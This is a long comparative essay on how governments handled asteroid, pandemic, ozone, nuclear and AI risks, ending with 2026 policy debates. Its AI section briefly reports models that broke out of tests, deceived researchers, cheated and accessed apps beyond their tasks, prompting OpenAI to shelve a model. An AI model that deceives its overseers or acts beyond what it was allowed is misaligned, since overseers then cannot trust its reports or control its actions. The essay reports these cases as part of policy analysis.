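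Before the crash, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos. Afterwards it took 33 minutes less, far more than the 73-second change NASA had set as the minimum for success. Debris thrown off the surface acted like rocket exhaust and made the push more than three times as strong as the crash alone. A European spacecraft has now reached the pair and taken the first close look at the damage. ESA's *Hera’s asteroid shows its crater face* reports that the crash flattened one entire side of Dimorphos.

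The crash changed the asteroid's speed by only about three millimeters a second, so this method needs years of warning. A change of one centimeter a second moves an asteroid about 3,000 kilometers in ten years, or about three times as far if the push lengthens or shortens its orbit. The Earth's radius is 6,400 kilometers, so a shift that large could turn a hit into a miss. With one year of warning, the same push would move the asteroid less than 1,000 kilometers.

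DART doesn't show that anyone could deflect an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. An asteroid ten kilometers wide has about 300,000 times the mass of Dimorphos. For asteroids that large, safety still depends on the search, which has found almost all of them and none on a collision course with Earth.

### The asteroid that might have hit in 2032

Soon afterwards, the warning system had its first serious test in two decades. On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes the response. Monitoring centers in Europe and the United States quickly identified a possible impact on December 22, 2032. Near the end of January the chance passed 1%, the level that triggers an official alert, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first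 notice of a potential impact. As the asteroid faded, the network coordinated observations by some of the world's largest telescopes.

On February 18, 2025, NASA put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth at 3.1%, the highest it had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.004% within a week, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

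A rise followed by a sudden fall is normal, and it doesn't mean that the astronomers made a mistake. Suppose they know only that an asteroid will be somewhere along a line 800,000 kilometers long, and that the Earth, about 12,700 kilometers wide, lies on that line. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1.6%. If better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 kilometers and the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to 3.2%. If the next measurements shorten the line so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

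The astronomers kept observing the asteroid after the danger to the Earth had passed, because it still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to show that it will miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometers and won't hit the Earth in the next hundred years. They expect new telescopes to find many more small asteroids that fade from view before anyone on the ground can work out their paths.

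The response was impressive, but governments faced an easy test. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), the asteroid was between 40 and 90 meters wide, large enough to wreck a city but far too small to threaten humanity. The alarm ended before anyone had to pay for a mission or decide which country should launch it. According to *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), planetary scientists recommended in 2022 that the next practice mission be a fast flyby of an asteroid about this size.

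### Warnings and preparation before 2020

Governments received many warnings about pandemics. In 2016 an international commission recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparing for them, but governments added far less. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up, warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It complained of a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments make great efforts during an outbreak and forget about them when it ends.

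American policy before 2020 fits this description well. After a bird flu scare in 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic. During the flu pandemic of 2009, the government handed out about 85 million high-filtration masks from the national stockpile and never fully replaced them. The White House created an office for global health security after the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, then merged it into other offices in 2018. Even so, an international index published in October 2019 ranked the United States the best prepared country in the world, which suggests that experts didn't know how to measure preparedness.

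South Korea is a counterexample. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there, and the public blamed the government for responding badly. The government then changed the law so it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In early 2020 South Korea was testing large numbers of people for COVID-19 while the United States was still struggling to make a test that worked.

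### The response to COVID-19

Global Issues' *The race to build a pandemic-proof world* (2026) reports an official COVID-19 death toll of over seven million, but many deaths went unrecorded. The WHO estimated that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died in normal years.

Once governments saw the danger, they spent heavily. The US Congress provided about $4.6 trillion, enough to fund the commission's $4.5 billion a year for a thousand years. Most of that money supported households, businesses and state governments, and some of it would have been needed even with better preparation. The United States also spent about $18 billion on speeding up vaccines, and Britain authorized the first thoroughly tested one less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Earlier research on MERS helped, so some of the work done after previous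 outbreaks had lasting value.

### Additions and cuts since the emergency

The pandemic led to several reforms. In 2022 governments created a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries prepare, but initial pledges totaled around $2 billion, compared with an estimated need for $10.5 billion a year in new international funding. In 2024 the WHO's members strengthened the rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. Many countries also kept monitoring wastewater for viruses.

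The United States reversed direction in 2025. Abramsky (2026), in *Experts Sound the Alarm*, estimates that state and local governments have lost about $11.4 billion for responding to pandemics since January 2025. Much of this was unspent COVID-19 money, and the federal health department defended the decision by saying the pandemic was over. The department also ended 22 projects to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind the fastest-developed COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the United States left the WHO.

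In July 2026, however, the federal health agencies asked for $53.3 billion over three years to prepare for emergencies, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota. The budget of the agency that develops emergency vaccines and drugs would rise from $1.8 billion this year to $13.7 billion next year. The total is what officials think they need, and Congress has to approve any increase.

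The stockpile's regular budget is a simple test of whether the pandemic permanently raised spending. It was $610 million in 2019 and is $750 million in 2026, a 23% increase. Prices have risen more than that, so the budget buys slightly less each year than it did before COVID-19.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The largest international reform is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted on May 20, 2025. It is legally binding in principle, but no country can sign it yet because governments haven't agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the latest target for the annex, a year later than planned.

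The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange in which a country that finds a dangerous new virus quickly shares samples and genetic data, and companies that use them give the WHO part of what they produce. The figure in the agreement is 20% of a company's production during a pandemic, at least half of it donated. Poorer countries want these benefits guaranteed because they lose their bargaining power once they hand over a virus. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples, saying that companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford. During COVID-19, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply.

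African governments have proposed that countries or regions keep control of samples and data. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, explains that a manufacturer would need one contract with the country or region for access and another with the WHO to share the benefits. The objection is that companies can often get a virus's genetic sequence elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate replied that this isn't the same as timely, lawful access that everyone can trace, and that countries will share more readily if they can see what they get back.

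It is hard to call this dispute neglect. Diplomats have met repeatedly, and *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some of them saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. The delay is still dangerous because another pandemic could start before they finish.

### Testing "panic and neglect"

The phrase implies a burst of spending during an emergency, then a return to roughly the old level. The American stockpile fits this pattern almost perfectly. The international record fits less well, because the Pandemic Fund and the stronger WHO rules are still in place, and South Korea's reforms after MERS don't fit at all.

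The word "neglect" also fits poorly because it suggests forgetting, and Americans are still arguing about COVID-19. In CIDRAP's *The pandemic debate the US isn't having*, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm describes a Senate hearing with Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's best-known infectious disease expert, at which senators repeated old arguments about who was to blame and hardly discussed the next pandemic. Osterholm wants a bipartisan inquiry like the one after the September 11 attacks. "Panic and backlash" might describe the United States since 2025 better, because officials have dismantled programs they associated with the last emergency.

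Elsewhere, distraction seems a more likely cause than anger. Cullinan (2026), in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*, thinks other crises have made world leaders less willing to prepare for pandemics. At a health conference in October 2026, officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat pandemic preparation as national security rather than optional health spending, according to Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*. The executives would profit from this, but defense budgets are also harder to cut.

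### Why the outcomes differed

| | Asteroids | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Astronomers can calculate it for each known object | Historians can estimate a rough frequency |
| Remedy | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Many billions a year, in every country |
| Owner | NASA, with a legal target and deadline | Several agencies, the states and the WHO |
| Recent memory | One explosion that killed nobody | Millions of deaths since 2020 |
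| Political blame | Almost none | Bitter and continuing |

Memory alone is the easiest of these explanations to reject. If people guarded mainly against dangers they could remember, pandemics would have the lasting program and asteroids would have almost nothing. Memory did seem to help in South Korea, so perhaps it helps only when people agree on what went wrong.

A calculable probability helped with the asteroid 2024 YR4, because a chance of impact above 1% set off an alert without anyone having to argue for it. It explains less about budgets, because pandemics have been frequent enough to justify far more spending than governments now provide, even without a precise forecast.

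The remedy's cost and how long it lasts probably matter more. Once astronomers have worked out an asteroid's path, they need to check it only occasionally. Masks and drugs expire, and trained staff leave if nobody pays them. NASA could neglect the large asteroids for ten years and lose little, but a pandemic program that stops for ten years has to start almost from scratch. Pandemic measures also have to reach everyone. Cullinan describes a commission that studied 20 countries' responses to COVID-19 and found that technical plans failed people who lived in crowded homes or couldn't afford to stop working. In Indonesia, people without a national identity number couldn't get vaccinated.

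Giving one agency clear responsibility also helped, though less than one might expect. Congress set NASA a numerical target and a 2020 deadline, so auditors could measure exactly how far behind it was. The embarrassment may have helped NASA win money for the new telescope, but it still missed the deadline by years. In the United States, new presidents have often closed the offices most clearly responsible for pandemics.

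Blame is a plausible reason why the American pandemic program went backwards instead of just shrinking. The response to the pandemic closed schools, which the search for asteroids never did. But blame doesn't always prevent reform. South Koreans blamed their government for its handling of MERS, and it was better prepared for the next outbreak.

### What two cases can establish

All five differences except memory favored asteroids, so comparing the two cases can't show which mattered most. Any one may have been enough, or several may have been needed together. Chance also played a part, since the asteroid program grew partly because NASA wanted somewhere to send astronauts.

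Two cases can still refute a general rule. Governments have acted against asteroids, so they do sometimes address an extinction-level danger that nobody has experienced. The United States after COVID-19 shows that a terrible disaster is not always enough to make a country prepare for the next one.

Supervolcanoes, a third natural danger, help somewhat in separating the causes. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from one at about one in 10,000 this century, a hundred times the risk from asteroids. Nobody gets the blame for volcanoes, yet no government has a program against supervolcanoes comparable to NASA's search for asteroids, so freedom from blame is not enough to bring about such a program. The most obvious missing factor is a cheap remedy. Nobody knows how to stop an eruption, though governments could still prepare to feed people after one.

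Addressing these dangers did not require anyone to give up something they wanted to keep. NASA could look for asteroids without first persuading a rival power to disarm.

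## Ozone loss, nuclear weapons and AI: three case histories

Unlike asteroids, ozone loss, nuclear weapons and AI are dangers that people create and that some people gain from. Chemical companies made money from the gases that thinned the ozone layer, governments believe their nuclear weapons protect them, and AI companies hope to sell shares at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. Even so, governments have brought ozone loss largely under control and have dismantled most of the world's nuclear warheads.

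### How governments saved the ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the ozone layer, break apart in ultraviolet light and release chlorine. The chlorine is not used up when it destroys ozone, so one atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. Nobody had yet measured any damage, and manufacturers disputed the theory. But Americans began to buy fewer sprays, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Public interest then faded, and world production of CFCs was growing again by the early 1980s.

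In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. Ozone loss is worst in the Antarctic because a ring of winds traps very cold air there (NOAA, 2026). Clouds form in this air, and chlorine and bromine destroy ozone after interacting with the cloud particles.

The ozone hole alarmed people much more than the theory had, since anyone could see it on a map and it threatened them with a familiar disease, skin cancer. In 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the American interior secretary, preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty, and the ridicule that followed helped the treaty's supporters. That September governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The best evidence that CFCs caused the hole came from research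 flights the same month, so the negotiators had acted before scientists settled the question.

The treaty made sense even for a country acting only in its own interest. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If no other country had taken part, the benefits to Americans would still have been about 65 times the cost. The free-rider problem was therefore much weaker than it is for most global dangers.

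DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986. It expected to sell the substitutes, and a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay to phase them out. Governments tightened the limits as the evidence improved, and rich countries had stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996.

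Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out almost 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis*. A model that NASA scientists published in 2009 suggests that two-thirds of the world's ozone would otherwise have disappeared by 2065. That probably wouldn't have caused human extinction, but it would have damaged crops and caused a great deal of cancer.

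Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Forecasts from the 2022 scientific assessment, reported in Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*, have ozone returning to its 1980 level by 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The ozone hole also varies with the weather. In 2025 it was one of the weakest in over two decades, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. In 2026 an unusually strong ring of winds made it the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA's scientists said it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometers larger if CFC levels were still as high as in 2000.

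### Keeping the ozone layer safe

Some substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too, under an amendment that 164 parties have ratified, according to Carbon News. President Trump signed American legislation on these reductions during his first term at the request of industry groups, the environmental lawyer Durwood Zaelke recalls in Bartels's *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts*. Chemical companies again saw an advantage in rules that would create a market for newer products.

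The treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that production would fall. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the typical leak at 3.6% and found that production has risen. Without new measures, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

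Scientists can find such problems only if they keep measuring the air. In 2018 they discovered that someone was still making a banned CFC. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after they published their findings. But the monitoring network is shrinking, and the UN's weather agency says the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Letting the network shrink is a better example of complacency than anything governments were doing about ozone in 2013.

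Tegmark was wrong to include ozone loss among the dangers that humanity was neglecting. By the time he wrote, every country had ratified the Montreal Protocol, and ozone-destroying chlorine in the air had been falling for over a decade. The treaty's fund for poorer countries had about $150 million a year. That was roughly twice what he thought humanity spent on all the dangers on his list, which he put at a millionth of world output.

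### What Arkhipov did

Tegmark's favorite example of an unknown hero comes from October 27, 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban Missile Crisis. American warships had surrounded a Soviet submarine, B-59, and were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. Their crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo.

The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board. He said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo while the submarine was still underwater. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* repeats the popular version, in which three officers had to agree to the launch and Vasili Arkhipov refused.

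Peace News compares this with the account in *Nuclear Folly*, by the historian Serhii Plokhy, which draws on the memories of two other officers. They placed the worst moment after the submarine had surfaced, when an American plane fired tracer bullets close by and dropped devices that gave off blinding flashes. Savitsky thought he was under attack, hurried below and ordered the torpedo made ready. A signals officer following him got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight, which left Arkhipov on the bridge. Arkhipov saw an American destroyer signaling an apology and told Savitsky to stop.

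The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports a slightly different version from the commander of another Soviet submarine. He said the signals officer blocked Savitsky's own way down, so the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. None of these witnesses saw what happened in the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but in a 1997 talk, his only known public statement on the incident, he never described his own part and used the word "nuclear" only when referring to a newspaper headline. Russia has not released the main records of the operation.

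Arkhipov probably helped calm a captain who was close to using a nuclear weapon, but the story that he refused his consent is much less certain. Nobody can know whether one torpedo would have led to a full nuclear war. His obscurity is poor evidence of public indifference, because the submarine commanders left the incident out of their report to Moscow and tried to suppress the story for decades. A Russian journalist revealed it in 1995, and few people outside Russia heard of it before 2002.

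### Protest and disarmament

Public alarm about nuclear weapons has not followed the size of the arsenals. According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did by the mid-1960s. A 1963 treaty had moved most nuclear tests underground, greatly reducing the radioactive fallout that had frightened parents. Yet the number of warheads in the world more than doubled over the next two decades, to about 70,000 in 1986.

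Fear of nuclear war returned around 1980, when relations between the superpowers worsened and NATO planned to put new American missiles in Europe. In June 1982 as many as a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and even larger numbers marched in Western Europe the next year. Television dramas showed what a nuclear attack would do to Kansas and the English city of Sheffield.

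At first the protesters seemed to have failed. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but it was nonbinding, and the new missiles arrived in Europe that autumn. *The Day After* hardly changed the public's views, but it may have affected President Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of the kind Europeans had marched against.

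The historian Lawrence Wittner gives protesters much of the credit for the disarmament that followed. Other historians credit Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons, or think Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviet Union to make concessions. Protest can't have been enough by itself, because the largest cuts came after the protests had died down and the Soviet Union had collapsed. But it may have made arms control safer for politicians. Liang and Kimball point out in *New START on the Brink* (2026) that the treaties behind these cuts had support from both Republicans and Democrats.

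According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), about 12,187 warheads remained in January 2026. That is about 83% below the peak, so some loss of public interest was reasonable. But 2,100 to 2,200 of these warheads are on high alert, and a war using only those could still kill an enormous number of people.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Vladimir Putin had proposed that both countries keep to the limits for another year. According to NTI, Trump first said this sounded "like a good idea", but in January he told *The New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires", and promised a better agreement. *No more New START* (Acheson, 2026) explains that his administration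 wanted to bring in China, which has so far refused to negotiate.

The missile limits of 1972 lapsed in 1977, and no replacement came into legal force until 1994, though both governments mostly kept to agreed limits for the first nine years of that gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* is therefore not quite right to call the current period the first since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on strategic nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) more carefully calls it the first time since the early 1970s with neither binding limits nor a new agreement under negotiation. The history offers some hope that countries can show restraint without a treaty, but restraint is easier when they are working toward one.

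SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, expects the number of warheads to start rising again as dismantling slows and countries deploy new weapons. China now has about 620 and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter as many as either the United States or Russia, but American advocates of nuclear weapons already cite its growth as a reason to deploy more. In May 2026 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had.

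The UN Secretary-General called New START's expiry a "grave moment" (Aris, 2026, *New START missile treaty expires*), but no crowds on the scale of 1982 gathered. The antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear International (2026) wrote that the treaty "quietly expired". A lack of films can't explain the muted response, because *A House of Dynamite*, a thriller about a nuclear missile heading for Chicago, had reached a huge audience on Netflix a few months earlier. People still name nuclear war first when pollsters ask what might end humanity. Public pressure might not have saved the treaty, since Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, but neither president had much reason to fear voters if he let it expire.

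The nuclear case supports Tegmark most clearly of the three. Governments spend vast sums on nuclear weapons and think about them constantly, so the danger gets plenty of attention. But efforts to reduce it have weakened, and most people who fear nuclear war haven't objected.

### AI warnings from 2014 to 2025

In 2014, Tegmark and his three co-authors complained, largely correctly, that hardly anyone was studying the dangers of advanced AI. The following January, the Future of Life Institute gathered researchers in Puerto Rico, and thousands of people signed an open letter supporting research on making AI safe and beneficial. Elon Musk gave $10 million for that research. Most politicians ignored the subject until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

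The appeals that followed asked for very different things.

| Appeal | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Stop training the most powerful systems for six months | No leading company stopped |
| Statement on AI risk, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Governments held summits and opened safety institutes |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Ban its development until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | No country banned it |
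| Letter from AI company staff, July 2026 | Create tools for slowing automated AI development | Two companies paused some training |

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the May 2023 statement, a single sentence that put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Few people could object to it, and it committed the signers to nothing. None of the three signed the 2025 call for a ban, which Tegmark's institute organized. Those who did sign included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people with no background in AI, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

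Governments' interest in AI risk rose and then fell. At a British summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. President Biden had just ordered companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

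### The warnings of autumn 2026

Attention returned quickly after AI agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One post in his thread had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it two days later.

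Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, said its more senior employees were more worried. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that heads of leading AI companies also called for a slowdown.

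Coxon left about two months before he would have received some of his Anthropic shares, according to *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. That is good evidence that he was sincere, and it is hard to reconcile with the suspicion, common among skeptics, that such warnings are meant to advertise AI by making it sound impressive. It isn't evidence that he was right, and people who choose to work on AI at a company founded over safety concerns probably worried more than most to begin with.

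Huxiu also reports that such people carry on because they think they can do more good inside a company than outside it, trust their own company more than its competitors, and believe that falling behind would itself be dangerous. Rivalry explains their behavior much better than complacency does, since they expect a serious chance of disaster and stay for these reasons. High salaries and valuable shares must also make the reasons easier to accept.

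### What companies did

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI gave up some sales by holding the model back, which no law required it to do.

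But the delay was short. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two related models that same month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some training over the summer while they investigated the incidents in which their models had acted without permission, but Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on August 28. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had strong reasons to look responsible and to keep improving their products.

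OpenAI says its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases. That may well be true, but outsiders can't easily check, because they don't know how quickly the company would otherwise have released its models. If the company decides not to release a model, it can still use the model internally and build on what it learned.

### What governments did

The laws now in force mostly require AI companies to disclose information. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as the first in any state to require annual independent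 audits, which begin in 2028. The European Union goes further and has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025.

These rules could expose a careless company, but the American ones do little to stop it. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, one-millionth of the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking. Fines of $25 persuaded many drivers to wear seat belts, but those drivers gave up almost nothing by complying, whereas an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival.

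In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the libertarian magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. Congress has not passed the bill. In November Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

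President Trump has changed his tone more than his policy. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He now seems to accept that the danger is real enough to need somebody in charge of it, but he has not accepted binding limits on what companies may build.

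### Whether AI still fits the charge

Concern about AI is widespread, and some of the strongest warnings come from people who build the technology, so society is no longer complacent in the sense that nobody is worried. The charge of complacency is still largely fair in the United States if it means a lack of rules that could stop a dangerous project. The pace of development is the strongest evidence for the charge, since the companies' pauses lasted weeks or months and more powerful models followed.

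People who think the response is too weak point to this difference between what developers say and what they do. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is over 100 million times the risk per hour of flight that regulators would accept from a single possible failure of an airliner. One figure covers a decade and the other an hour, but the gap would remain large under any plausible conversion. Senator Chris Van Hollen wants mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Sanders, Casar and Tegmark want to stop the development of superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe.

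Opponents of a ban think fear is producing bad law. *Reason* argues that the Sanders bill would criminalize AI systems already in use because its list of forbidden traits is so broad. A ban in one country could also let another take the lead, and delays to useful AI could lead to deaths by postponing new medicines. Other critics would keep the regulation but change its target. A 2024 study described by Huxiu argues that extinction warnings serve a few technology companies and draw attention away from problems such as fraud and discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on individuals' attention, though legislatures may differ.

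Both supporters and opponents of new laws can cite OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Opponents can say that the company found a fault before release and acted on it, as Pinker would expect of engineers. Supporters can reply that OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. A regulator that let an aircraft maker do all three would repeat the mistake of the 737 MAX. The supporters' argument is stronger, because one company's caution doesn't bind the others, and a single careless developer could cause a disaster.

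AI is also harder to regulate than CFCs were. DuPont could sell a different gas that cooled refrigerators just as well, but the abilities that make an AI system dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but they have no equally simple way to measure what a model can do. But training the largest models takes enormous data centers full of specialized chips, which governments could monitor more easily than software.

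The political response to AI has not been especially slow by historical standards. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs, and rich countries took another nine to end nearly all production of the gases. The first laws aimed at the most powerful AI models took effect 11 or 12 years after Tegmark's op-ed. The delay over CFCs was tolerable because the damage to the ozone layer built up over decades and has turned out to be reversible. If Hubinger is right about the next ten years, a response to AI as quick as the one to CFCs could still come too late.
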